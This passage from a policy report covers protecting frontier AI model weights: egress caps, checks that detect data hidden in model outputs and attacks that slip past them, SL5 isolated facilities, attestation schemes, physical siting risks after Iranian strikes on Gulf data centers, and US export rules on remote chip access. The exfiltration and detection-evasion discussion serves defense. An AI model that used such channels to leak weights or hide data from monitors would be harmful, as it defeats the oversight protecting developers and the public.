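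A public service is harder to fit under the cap. Suppose 10 million people each receive 2,000 tokens a day, or about 1,500 words. That is an average of 230,000 tokens per second, almost 16 times what the one-year cap allows. A link fast enough for this traffic could carry a terabyte of weights out in a little over three weeks. Compressing the traffic would allow a slower link and raise that time to between four and nine months. With 100 million such users, the same transfer would take less than three days without compression and about two to four weeks with it. These figures are for text only, and images, audio and video would need far more capacity.

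Thiergart and colleagues state that the cap assumes the weights are substantially larger than the output that has to leave, and they require other controls where this doesn't hold. Redwood Research argued that the assumption might roughly hold even for commercial models, because a company with huge demand for its best model would do better to spend more on training a better one. But its estimate of a model's lifetime output ranged up to a few orders of magnitude above the model's size, and its most hopeful scenario required compressing answers to 0.1 bits per token. The compression that Rinberg and colleagues measured works out to about 1.5 to 3 bits per token.

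A laboratory can't serve the public directly from a network built to the SL5 draft, because the draft prohibits all external connections. It would have to sell access to a different model or keep another copy of the same model at a less protected site. Keeping a second copy would undo much of the protection, since a thief would go to the weaker site.

### What gets past a cap

A thief would find it hard to use the full capacity of a busy link. Redwood Research points out that an attacker would have to either fake huge amounts of traffic or hide data in real users' answers, and those users might notice a drop in quality. An operator can also look for hidden data by checking whether each answer is what the model should have produced. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) tested such a check on four models. Some attacks got past it for 250 responses, but only by sending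 a few hundredths of a bit per token. At 0.03 bits per token, the service with 10 million users would take more than 36 years to leak a terabyte.

That result suggests a public service could make up for a loose cap with good checks on its output. The evidence is thin so far, and the method works only if the attacker hasn't also broken into the checking system.

Neither measure does much to protect small secrets. At the same 0.03 bits per token, a 256-bit encryption key fits into about 8,500 tokens, the length of a long report. An attacker who can send data openly, without hiding it, could send ten megabytes of research code in a little over five minutes at 250 kilobits per second. The egress cap protects the weights because they are large, but it offers almost no protection for a method that fits on a page. An intruder who controls the servers may also not need to steal the model, because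 he can use it where it is. Redwood Research considers this less harmful than the loss of the weights, but still a serious problem.

To enforce the cap, Redwood Research would use cables that physically can't carry more than the limit and several independent systems to count what passes, some built from hardware with a different manufacturing history. The operator also has to account for information in the timing of messages, which a simple count of bits would miss. Even then, the author gave only about a 25 percent chance that upload limits could cheaply force a thief to break into the building, and about a 60 percent chance that they are at least a useful line of defense. He says he is not a security expert, and his guesses predate the SL5 draft, but they are more modest than the draft's language about a hard cap.

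Rinberg and colleagues propose letting the most capable models send out far less data. A weaker model outside the enclave drafts an answer and asks the strong model ten yes-or-no questions about it. The strong model answers each with a single bit, and the weaker model revises its draft. The cap of 250 kilobits per second would allow 25,000 of these ten-question exchanges per second, or about 2 billion a day.

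In tests, ten bits closed 23 to 72 percent of the gap between the two models on easier benchmarks and 7 to 38 percent on harder ones. On the easier tasks, the weaker model did about as well when it answered the questions on its own, so much of the improvement came from the questions. The strong model also had the correct solution when it replied, which it wouldn't have in real use. The method shows that a very narrow channel can carry some useful help, but for now users would get much less than the protected model's full ability.

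### RAND's inference data center

The secure inference data center that RAND proposed in August 2026 gives up flexibility so that its designers can make much stronger claims about what can leave the facility. RAND intends it as an SL5 facility for models whose training is complete.

Data diodes control some of the traffic between the system's separate parts by making it one-way. A typical diode has a light source on one side, a detector on the other, and nothing that could transmit in reverse. Requests can then enter without opening a way out for the weights, whatever software an attacker has installed. Answers still have to leave, so diodes can't close the outbound channel, but they can restrict it to a known path where the operator can concentrate its limits and checks.

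RAND also relies on formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a design meets its specification in every case, not just the cases tested. It would apply this to the most critical components and to the protocols that govern traffic between the separate parts. Simple systems are easier to verify, so RAND keeps features to a minimum and builds for a single purpose, from the overall concept down to the circuits. Fixed software also helps, because any change could invalidate a proof. A proof covers only the design, so the rules on buildings, staff and suppliers are still needed to guard against threats such as someone swapping a chip on the way to the site.

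These limits matter less for the national security and emergency users RAND has in mind. A few thousand users need little outbound capacity, and some can wait months for a new version, which the developer can deliver by hand. Redwood Research suggested much the same arrangement, in which a courier carries the finished weights from a training site with even tighter limits to the place where people use them. The delay hardly matters if the courier makes only one trip per model.

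### Training on more than one campus

The one-facility rule conflicts most with commercial practice in training, where developers link several campuses to train a single model. They do this because it may be easier to get electricity at two sites than to get twice as much at one.

Single sites are already very large. According to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* (2026), researchers at the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratory estimate that the Anthropic and Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, draws 751 megawatts to run the equivalent of about 471,000 high-end processors, and that OpenAI's site at Abilene draws 295 megawatts. The SL5 rule would allow a very large training run at either site, but a company that owned both couldn't link them over a network to train one protected model with their combined power of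 more than 1,000 megawatts.

The conflict arises because standard training requires large, frequent exchanges of data. Groups of chips process different batches, and each group calculates how it would adjust the weights. The groups then combine their adjustments before starting the next batch. Every weight has an adjustment, so without compression a full exchange is about as large as the model itself, and a cap that lets out one copy of the weights per year allows only about one exchange per year. For a one-terabyte model, an exchange every ten seconds needs 800 gigabits per second. Even one exchange a day needs 93 megabits per second, or 365 times the one-year cap.

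Raising the cap only for training traffic wouldn't solve this, because the traffic is as sensitive as the weights. Someone who has an early copy of the model and records every later adjustment can reconstruct the finished version.

Developers can reduce the traffic by exchanging adjustments less often or compressing them, but this makes training less efficient. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* examines a design that limits the bandwidth between groups of chips so that they can run models but can hardly train them. It estimates that training under this limit would be at least 350 times less efficient with methods designed for scattered computers, and at least 1,000 times less efficient with adapted versions of standard methods. These figures come from the company's modeling, not a real training run, and assume much less bandwidth than a commercial link between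 campuses provides. They are more relevant to an SL5 enclave, where bandwidth would also be tightly limited.

The connections inside one rack of Nvidia's Blackwell chips carry 130 terabytes per second, and those in a rack of its successor, Rubin, carry 260, according to VentureBeat. The Blackwell figure is about 10,000 times the capacity of a 100-gigabit link at the edge of a data center. Training across sites therefore requires keeping the heaviest traffic inside the racks and sending only a small remainder over the link between sites.

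Thiergart and colleagues speculate that two sites could train a model together under their rule by using reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that score well. The sites would exchange their adjustments to the model once a day on physical drives. Drives can easily handle the volume, since a courier who delivers 100 terabytes a day matches a link of more than 9 gigabits per second. However, the two sites' copies of the model would diverge for a day between exchanges, whereas ordinary training combines results continually. Reinforcement learning may tolerate this better because the chips spend much of their time generating attempts, which each site can do alone. The daily deliveries would also give the guards more to do, since every drive that leaves the building is a chance to steal the model.

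If neither secure links nor couriers prove practical, a company that wants SL5 protection will need one site with enough power for its largest training run. This would rule out many otherwise suitable sites and put more of the company's computing in one place, where a single attack on the power supply or cooling could stop it.

### Sending the weights to someone else's site

Some customers want the reverse of the SL5 arrangement and insist on running a model on machines they control, for example in a cloud within their country's borders. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) describes a scheme for this called Weight Custody Manifest, from the confidential computing company OPAQUE. The developer ships its weights encrypted and sets conditions for unlocking them. The customer's machine requests a one-time challenge from a key server and returns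 a signed attestation that covers the challenge and the machine's hardware and running software. If everything matches the developer's conditions, the server releases a key that only that machine and software can use. The developer can refuse later requests if the conditions change.

OPAQUE reports that it ran the exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in two commercial clouds. The public test suite is weaker evidence because its 91 checks use made-up certificates and do not verify the GPU.

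A customer who extracts the chip's signing key can also forge the proof, which is the usual weakness of remote attestation, as OPAQUE acknowledges. Refusing later requests won't bring back weights the customer has already copied. That risk may be acceptable between two companies that could sue each other, but it is a poor one to take when the host is a rival state or might have to obey a rival state.

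### What laboratories have tried

Companies have started with the egress cap. In May 2025, Anthropic reported that it had put preliminary limits on the data leaving the systems that hold its weights. The limits weren't yet low enough to make theft very difficult, but setting them had forced the company to learn how data left its systems, which made intrusions easier to detect. The limits were part of a security standard that didn't cover attacks by states that target the company specifically. Anthropic added that it might eventually have to move weights to isolated networks.

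Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* reports that in May 2026, after initial discussions, the company was skeptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive. The roadmap adds that by October the company had built prototype environments and was running workloads in them to measure the loss of productivity. It had put little effort into corresponding physical security, but it planned to deploy inference systems in isolated environments in the near future. According to MATS, the SL5 team is also working with leading laboratories on mock SL5 data centers.

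Anthropic's plan to begin with inference makes sense because answers contain much less data than training traffic. The October update doesn't estimate the lost productivity. An estimate would help settle whether a laboratory in a close race would accept such a network before a theft forced it to.

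## Which countries and regions are safe enough to host advanced AI computing?

A company that keeps its best model on one campus depends heavily on the country around it. Walls, mantraps and egress caps help prevent theft, but they do little against a government that orders the company to hand something over or an enemy that wants to destroy the site. Until 2026, the danger of military attack was mostly speculative, but the war between Iran, the United States and Israel has since produced evidence.

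### Amazon's losses in the Gulf

After American and Israeli strikes in February 2026, Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host US forces. On March 1, drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and a third in Bahrain was damaged by a strike nearby. AWS reported structural damage and power cuts. In some places, water from the fire suppression systems caused further damage.

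The sites had the usual physical security against intruders. AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry's vulnerability to physical disasters* lists guards, fences, video surveillance and alarms. Ginger Matchett of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, said that protection had largely focused on cyberattacks (Liu and Eadicicco, 2026, *Trump helped build the Middle East's AI ambitions*).

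AWS divides each of its regions into at least three availability zones, which are separate groups of data centers within 100 kilometers of each other, close enough for data to pass between them quickly. If a fire or power failure stops one zone, the others can usually take over. This depends on zones rarely failing together, but in a war the same attacker can reach all of them. In April, a second zone in Bahrain failed and the whole region went offline.

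On September 15, AWS acknowledged that it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or only in one of its three UAE zones. The damage in Bahrain exceeded what AWS's multi-zone services were designed to withstand, according to the update cited in Reuters' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. Most customers had already left, because AWS began advising them to move after the March strike, several weeks before the second zone failed. A faster series of strikes might not have given them enough time. Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, reported that work was continuing on the other two UAE zones and that AWS would give its next update on Bahrain in early 2027. In late October, EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) reported that services in Bahrain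 and parts of the UAE had still not been restored.

These were general cloud data centers, and AP described the early disruption as localized and limited. A large AI campus would be harder to replace, since few other sites have tens of thousands of idle accelerators. The model weights, its most valuable data, are easier to save because they fit on a few drives that the owner can store on another continent, though each backup is another copy to guard against theft.

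Iran appears to have chosen its targets deliberately. Brookings reports that Iranian state media claimed the Revolutionary Guards attacked the Bahrain facility because it supported American military and intelligence operations. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) blames Washington for making Gulf data centers serve its military as well as civilian customers. In late March, the Guards published a list of 18 companies they might attack, including American technology companies and the Emirati AI firm G42. An owner judging a location therefore has to consider who else uses the site and for what purpose.

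### Four risks, and what an agreement can do about them

Brookings sorts the dangers of overseas sites into four kinds: compromise (theft, sabotage and covert access), jurisdiction (the host state's legal power over the site), dependency (the leverage the host gains once a company or country relies on computing there) and physical vulnerability. Contracts and treaties can reduce some of these dangers much more than others.

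| Risk | What an agreement with the host can do | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Compromise | Give the owner control over construction, hiring, entry and inspections | Spies who ignore the agreement, including the host's own |
| Jurisdiction | Limit orders to disclose data or change how the site operates | A later government that changes the law or breaks its word |
| Dependency | Set notice periods, compensation and the right to remove chips | Buildings and power supplies that the owner can't move |
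| Physical attack | Commit the host to air defense and a share of the repair costs | An attacker who never signed anything |

A treaty reduces jurisdictional risk more than other risks, because the host government both creates that risk and signs the treaty. The treaty's value still depends on the remedies available after a breach. A court or arbitrator can award money for a seized building, but that can't undo the copying of a model.

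Brookings is most definite about physical attack, and says that an agreement with the host country can't guarantee the hardware's safety. A settlement with Iran would protect Gulf data centers better than any lease clause, but a cloud company can't negotiate such a settlement.

Dependence on computing hosted abroad could also draw the United States into new defense commitments. Brookings warns that this may happen if training clusters concentrate abroad as the world's most advanced chip production has in Taiwan, although the comparison is imperfect. Taxpayers would then bear part of the cost of a location that looked cheap to the company.

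### Which work may go where

Companies already build abroad and serve users around the world from those sites, so Brookings thinks whether to do so is the wrong question. None of the four risks necessarily rules out a foreign site. Their severity depends on who operates the site, what runs there, and how closely the host's aims match American ones. Brookings therefore asks which assets and workloads may go to which countries, and on what conditions. It promised a framework for answering this over the nine months from August 2026. The project has funding from Google's charitable arm, and Google has a commercial interest in the answer.

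The answer depends on what the site is used for. A site that runs an older model for local customers holds weights that are less valuable to a thief, and if a drone hits it, the operator can send requests to another country with a short delay. A site that trains a leading company's next model holds the newest weights and much of the company's research code, and if it goes down, training may stop for months.

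A company has good reason to send its most sensitive work abroad for electricity, money or speed only if it can't get them at home.

### The case for building abroad

Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* models the returns on data centers and finds that they depend more on how soon a site gets power than on energy prices or tax breaks. A one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data center more than $500 million over its life, or over 5 percent of its total value. At that rate, opening a year earlier is worth roughly as much as avoiding a 10 percent chance of losing the whole site halfway through its life. An investor could therefore reasonably accept some risk of war to get power sooner. This calculation excludes harm to anyone else, such as from the loss of a model to a hostile state.

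The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) reports that projects totaling about 2,300 gigawatts are waiting to connect to the American grid, and some will wait for years. In the UAE, state-backed bodies plan the power plants, the transmission lines and much of the demand together. They are building a $6.1 billion solar and battery project that will supply one gigawatt around the clock from 2027, and a one-gigawatt gas plant specifically for data centers.

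The UAE doesn't have this much electricity going unused, however. Its data centers used about 3 terawatt-hours in 2025. The first gigawatt of the planned campus near Abu Dhabi would need almost three times as much, and the full five gigawatts would need a quarter of what the country now uses. The UAE's advantage is how fast it can build, though the United States isn't always slower. Brookings ranks the United States among the fastest countries at getting power to new sites, partly because developers install their own plants instead of waiting for the grid. Local opposition may be harder to get around. Some American counties have stopped approving data centers, and several states are considering moratoriums.

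Gulf sovereign wealth funds can also take large stakes in AI infrastructure at a time when several leading developers depend on private capital. Washington gets diplomatic concessions. The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in data centers in the United States in return for Nvidia chips and other American technology.

Chatbots gain little from being hosted near their users, but a government may still want computing within its borders so that its own agencies and companies can count on it. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, says the first phase of the site near Abu Dhabi will have enough capacity to connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced models. A host with that goal gains more than rent from the site, so it has its own reasons to keep it running.

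### The Gulf as a test case

The UAE-US AI Campus was to cover 26 square kilometers and draw up to five gigawatts. G42 is building the first phase, the one-gigawatt Stargate UAE, for about $30 billion. OpenAI and Oracle are to operate it. In October, G42's data center division expected the first 200 megawatts by the end of 2026.

In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE, one of the largest AI projects outside the United States, as a possible target. The video included a map of the site, whose location wasn't public at the time. Two people later confirmed to Reuters that the complex is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has itself been attacked (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*).

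The danger has continued into the autumn. In October, the speaker of Iran's parliament threatened any government or company in the region that gives money, land or energy to AI firms Iran considers complicit in the war. In November, US Central Command reported that two Iranian drones had been downed on their way to Bahrain, according to The New Arab's *US says thwarted Iranian drone attack on Bahrain*. At the end of that month, Mohsen Rezaei, head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, said that attacks on data centers could set off the "greatest economic crisis of the century". *Iran threatens US-owned data centers* (Cook, 2026) reports that he tied the threat to any new American strikes. Rezaei has an interest in making the damage sound as large as possible, and *Iran threatens to turn America's AI boom into an economic nightmare* (Stephen N R, 2026) points out that American AI doesn't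 depend on the Gulf alone.

OpenAI's commitment to Abu Dhabi is unclear. In September, *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reported that the company hadn't signed a lease there. A month earlier, OpenAI had leased a ten-gigawatt campus from SoftBank's SB Energy, twice the planned size of the whole Emirati campus (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*). The unsigned lease is weak evidence about what OpenAI thinks of the risk, because it could reflect fear of missiles or ordinary bargaining over price.

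OpenAI is still pursuing business in the UAE. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, signed several agreements in Abu Dhabi on November 2 while seeking Gulf money for a new funding round. Al-Monitor's *OpenAI's Altman signs UAE energy, government deals amid Gulf funding push* (2026) describes the main one as a plan to use AI throughout the state oil company, which is a different commitment from hosting a leading model in a local data center.

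Other companies are also keeping their options open. EnterpriseAM found that work on more than $100 billion of large AI projects in the Gulf had generally continued, despite some delays and a sharp rise in insurance costs. In September, Microsoft announced more than $10 billion of investment in the region by 2030, of which $2 billion was new. But Tahir Gok, a consultant, told EnterpriseAM that the boards of several international developers had become more cautious about further projects. Companies that have already spent billions have a strong reason to finish, so decisions about new sites will be a better measure of their confidence.

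On this evidence, the Gulf is a reasonable place for computing that an operator can replace, such as regional services with copies elsewhere, but a poor one for a leading laboratory's main training site or the only copy of anything. Similar doubts apply to any location within weapons range of a capable enemy that has a motive to attack. Modern War Institute's *Data center warfare* predicts that very large campuses will become high-value targets and that new hubs will change defense planning, particularly in the Indo-Pacific.

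### Bunkers, interceptors and dispersal

The UAE is now trying to make its sites harder to destroy. Six people familiar with the plans told Reuters that a network of smaller data centers across the country would replace the single campus. Officials are considering underground halls, and sites inside mountains for the most sensitive data, such as the military's. The redesign also includes interceptors, jamming equipment and probably blast-resistant concrete. Reuters couldn't establish how the changes would affect cost or schedule, and G42 said work was progressing as planned.

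Some defenses are fairly cheap. Security analysts told EnterpriseAM that operators can put up nets to catch drones and jammers to throw them off course. Systems that shoot drones down cost much more, and none stops everything. Iran has fired more than 2,800 drones and missiles at the UAE, by Hindustan Times' count. A defense that stopped 99 percent would still have let at least 28 through, and the March strikes disabled whole data centers with far fewer. Brookings doubts that even air defense and reinforced construction can reliably protect a site from long attacks by swarms of cheap drones.

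Building underground protects the chips better but costs more. Larry Hall, who sells converted bunkers in Kansas, told Semafor (*Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war*) that a new hardened data center below ground costs more than $2,000 per square foot in the United States, twice the price of one above ground. Forbes cites an estimate of $12 million per megawatt for land, power and building, excluding chips. As a rough upper limit, doubling all of that would add $12 billion to the cost of a one-gigawatt site. Hindustan Times puts the full cost of such a site at $50 billion or more, so building underground would add up to about a quarter.

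For a deeply buried data center, delay could cost more than construction. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) estimates that one takes three to five times as long to build as a standard data center. If the standard site takes two years, the buried one opens at least four years later. At the Carnegie Endowment's rate for lost time, scaled up to one gigawatt, a four-year delay would cost more than $20 billion. According to Data Center Richness, most existing underground data centers avoid much of the digging by using old mines, caves or military shelters. To do the same, the UAE would need such a space in the right place and large enough for an AI cluster.

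A buried data center still needs chillers or cooling towers in the open air, and its power usually arrives through surface equipment, so an attacker may be able to shut down the chips without reaching them. Burial therefore protects better against permanent losses, such as the data AWS couldn't recover, than against interruptions in service. EnterpriseAM suggests keeping spare transformers and cooling parts on hand, which would shorten an interruption.

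Spreading computing across several sites makes each strike less damaging. But every extra site needs its own grid connection, generators and cooling, as The National points out, and splitting a training cluster can slow it down. Under the SL5 draft, every site that holds the weights would also need the full set of protections, so ten small sites would be harder to defend against spies than one large site, even though they would be easier to defend against drones.

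Separate sites may also share weaknesses. Much of the Gulf's fresh water comes from desalination plants, and Liu and Eadicicco report concern that attacks on these plants could cut off water that data centers need for cooling. Amazon's zones were separate, but all were within Iran's reach, as is the whole of the UAE. A second site on another continent would so protect a service from a regional war far better than one in Fujairah, though it would not meet the Emirati government's wish to keep computing at home.

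Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told EnterpriseAM that the cost of hardening Gulf data centers makes them harder to justify as an investment, or at least less predictable. He already opposed large American sites there before the war because, he argued, they make the United States too dependent on other countries. The cost of protection strengthens his case because it reduces the advantages in price and construction speed that attracted companies to the Gulf.

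### Remote and federal land in the United States

Hosting AI computing at home removes a foreign government's legal powers and leverage over the site, but it doesn't stop spies and only partly protects against attack. Bisnow, a property news outlet, points out that Ukraine has hit targets more than a thousand miles inside Russia with long-range drones, and others with short-range drones that its agents smuggled across the border. An attacker could launch cheap drones at an American data center from inside the country or from a neighboring one. *Data centers at risk* (2025), from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, describes American data centers as dual-use because military networks depend on them, and calls for the government to treat them as national defense assets.

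The US federal government has offered some of its own land. In January 2025, President Biden's executive order on AI infrastructure required the Defense and Energy Departments to find at least three sites each for advanced AI data centers. President Trump revoked that order in July and issued one to speed up permitting and open federal land, including military land, to data centers. The Energy Department then chose four of its sites: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. In October 2025, the Air Force invited companies to lease land on five bases.

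Such places suit the SL5 draft's outer layers well. They have room for fences and guarded zones, and a company that builds there can avoid sharing a data center with a competitor. Several have a long history of guarding nuclear materials. But a land lease doesn't include vetting for the company's researchers or shielding for its racks. Whether the government's guards would also protect the tenant depends on the lease terms.

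A military base is also a target in wartime, as Al Dhafra was, and attacks on the runway may damage a data center next door. The base also gives an attacker an easier excuse for hitting the data center deliberately. A state would probably be reluctant to let foreign inspectors onto a base, which matters if the site ever has to show compliance with a treaty. A former nuclear site in open country has most of the same space with fewer of these problems.

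### Data centers as targets between great powers

States may one day attack rivals' data centers because of the AI being developed there. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt, and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang argue that any great power will sabotage a rival's project before it produces an AI that could dominate that power or escape control. They expect each side's knowledge of this to deter the other, a situation they call mutual assured AI malfunction.

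The sabotage could escalate in stages. A state would start by spying on the project, then use insiders or hackers to spoil training runs without leaving obvious traces. Open cyberattacks on cooling systems and power plants would come next, followed by missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues think missile strikes are probably unnecessary, because the quieter methods should work.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that large AI data centers should be far from cities, as missile silos were during the Cold War, so that an attack would kill fewer people. They also argue that states shouldn't try to make data centers invulnerable, because bunkers would be unaffordable and open to sabotage during construction, and even rumors of fortification could frighten a rival into acting early. They suggest a mutual understanding not to fortify them, modeled on the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet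 Union limited their defenses against ballistic missiles.

Putting a data center in a remote area protects the neighbors but not the data center, and it may make an attack more tempting because fewer civilians would die. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves criticize the idea of running an AI project like a secret weapons program at a desert compound, which satellites could easily watch and missiles could destroy. They object mainly to the attempt at a monopoly, which would alarm China wherever the project was located.

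The advice on bunkers conflicts with what the UAE is doing, but both could be right, depending on the attacker's motive. Iran hit the Gulf sites to punish its enemies, and an attacker with that motive may give up on a target that is too hard to destroy. A state that believes its survival is at stake won't be deterred as easily, and may strike before the bunkers are finished.

The March attacks support the claim that data centers are easy to damage. They are much weaker evidence that fear of superior AI would lead one great power to bomb another's data centers. Iran was already at war, and it hit ordinary cloud services in third countries. An attack on American or Chinese soil would risk war between nuclear powers. Ukraine's strikes on Russia show that a country with nuclear weapons can still be attacked on its own territory, but those strikes also came during a war.

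A government frightened by a rival's AI work would also need to know which building houses a dangerous project, and satellite images can't show that. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to accept inspections so that rivals can tell such a project from an ordinary consumer service. The inspections might use AI systems that examine code on-site and report only whether it follows the rules. Without inspections, rivals may assume that a closed site houses a dangerous project.

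## What do governments require of the places where chips and models are hosted?

Existing law has a narrower aim than the inspections Hendrycks and colleagues want. Much of it is meant to keep Chinese companies from using American chips. Since November 2026, the main American rule has covered companies that rent the chips as well as those that buy them.

That rule is *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls. BIS issued it as an interim final rule, which binds companies while the agency is still collecting comments. It took effect on November 19, and the comment period runs until mid-January 2027. The rule uses the term "Super Intelligence" for AI because of a presidential order.

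### From selling chips to renting them out

American suppliers already needed a license to sell advanced AI chips to a company headquartered in China, even if the company wanted them in another country. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* dates that requirement to November 2023. But BIS advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that its rules did not cover providing computing power over a network, including by rental, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

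A Chinese company that couldn't buy the best chips could therefore rent time on them abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) links this to the sudden rise of Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand among the leading importers of AI chips.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security now regulates the rental of computing power by controlling exports of the hardware. A supplier needs a license to ship advanced chips, or servers that contain them, if it knows they are going to a data center that will give restricted companies access to more than 12 million in total processing performance, the export rules' measure of a chip's computing power. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in one of 24 countries under a US arms embargo. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists China,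 Russia, Iran and North Korea among them.

The duty continues after delivery. If a data center in Germany buys chips to serve German customers and later rents enough of them to a Chinese company, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer within Germany, and the operator needs a license even though the chips haven't moved. This applies whether or not the operator imported the chips itself. American cloud companies get no exception for their data centers abroad, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

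The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will decide data center applications case by case. On paper, this is more lenient than its policy on direct sales to restricted countries, which it presumes it will refuse. The main exception is for less powerful chips bound for China and Macau, such as Nvidia's H200, which BIS moved to case-by-case review in January 2026 for sales that meet certain conditions. Under these policies, a Chinese company might get permission to rent chips that it has almost no chance of buying. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) notes that BIS hasn't explained what will count in its decisions on data centers, so nobody can yet say how often this will happen.

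### How much computing is 12 million TPP?

An Nvidia H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 of them. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites TechCrunch's figure of 750. That many GPUs would cost between $19 million and $30 million at the single-GPU prices Fortune reports. The Anthropic and Amazon site in Indiana has several hundred times as much computing power as the threshold.

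The threshold is also low compared with earlier policy. According to WilmerHale, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have let a company receive more than twice this amount as a small order, without a license. Because the limit is set in TPP, it takes fewer chips to reach it as they become more powerful. For a chip three times as powerful as the H100, about 250 would be enough.

BIS defines aggregate TPP as the sum of the TPP of all the chips in a group, regardless of how long a customer uses them. Read literally, this would let a Chinese company rent 700 H100s for a year (about 6 million chip-hours) and stay below the limit, while another that rented 800 for a day (19,200 chip-hours) would exceed it.

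An older control covers part of the gap below the threshold. BIS maintains that suppliers have needed a license since 2023 if a restricted company remotely uses more than half of a data center's computing power. On this reading, a supplier would need a license for a small site with 500 H100s, all rented to one Chinese firm, even though the site has only 7.9 million TPP. The supplier would not need one if the firm rented the same 500 chips in a data center with 5,000.

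### Adding up linked data centers

The rule applies whether the customer's 12 million TPP is in one data center or divided among "linked" data centers, whose networks let them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system. The link can be purely digital, so the sites may be on different continents.

Say a cloud company rents a Chinese customer 300 H100s in each of three cities. Each site provides 4.7 million TPP, well under the limit. If the company's software can move the customer's work among the sites, the total is 14.2 million TPP and the company needs a license.

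Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) finds that the rule doesn't settle whether an operator must add together the computing it provides to separate restricted companies. For example, two unrelated Chinese firms with 400 H100s each would exceed the limit only if their computing were added together. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advises operators with several sites to consider keeping the machines that serve restricted customers separate from the rest.

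The definition also seems not to cover a customer who rents from several unconnected providers. Three companies could each supply 700 H100s without knowing about the others. Chips scattered this way would be poorly suited to training one large model, but they could easily run copies of a finished one.

### Knowing the customer's customer

A supplier must get information from a foreign data center about how it checks its customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data center can't or won't provide enough information, the US Bureau of Industry and Security presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. In export law, knowledge also includes awareness that something is highly probable, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To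 Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains.

The checks go beyond the data center's direct customers. A license may be needed if a customer in an unrestricted country uses the machines to train, help train or provide a model for a Chinese company. An operator in Norway that rents to a Dutch software firm may have to ask what that firm sells in China. Katten recommends contracts that ban use or resale by restricted companies and give the operator the right to audit, suspend and terminate.

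Suppliers that ship without a license must also warn the recipient that a later change of use may require one, and must record the warning, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). The warning matters most for secondhand equipment, because a later owner may otherwise not know about the license requirement.

Although these duties produce many records, BIS still depends on operators to identify their customers correctly and measure how much computing each receives. A customer that hides its Chinese owner behind a shell company, or an operator that understates how much computing it rents out, would defeat the system unless someone checked the records against the machines.

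An exception covers "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content for users of shops and social media. The supplier has to tell BIS who the customer is, how much computing it gets and what checks the supplier made. Systems that generate text, images, audio, video or software don't qualify. Compliance is hard to check from outside, since the same chips can rank videos and train a language model on the same day.

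### The deadline for existing operators

Data centers that were already providing a "significant volume" of computing to restricted companies have 90 days to get a license, or they "face future export restrictions". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer puts the deadline at February 17, 2027, and stresses that the operator must have the license by then, not just have applied for it.

The rule doesn't define "significant volume" for this purpose. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) suggests the term probably includes anything above 12 million TPP. The rule also doesn't specify what happens to an operator that applies in time but gets no response before the deadline. Katten found a contradiction over recommender systems, which are exempt in one part of the text but lose their permission after 90 days in another.

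These operators also face a problem with earlier deals, because BIS asks companies that have violated the 2023 control to report themselves. Many had read that control as covering chip sales but not rentals, a natural reading given what BIS had said about cloud computing. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* mocks the agency for discovering a ban that nobody had noticed, and Morrison Foerster calls the agency's claims about earlier deals contestable.

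Lawyers also doubt that BIS has the authority for everything in the rule. WilmerHale notes that the agency had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill Congress hasn't passed that would extend export controls to cloud access, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. BIS answers that its rule is "a logical extension of existing controls". That argument is strongest for new shipments, where the agency has long been able to ask what a buyer will do with the goods, and weaker when an operator only signs a new customer, because nothing is shipped.

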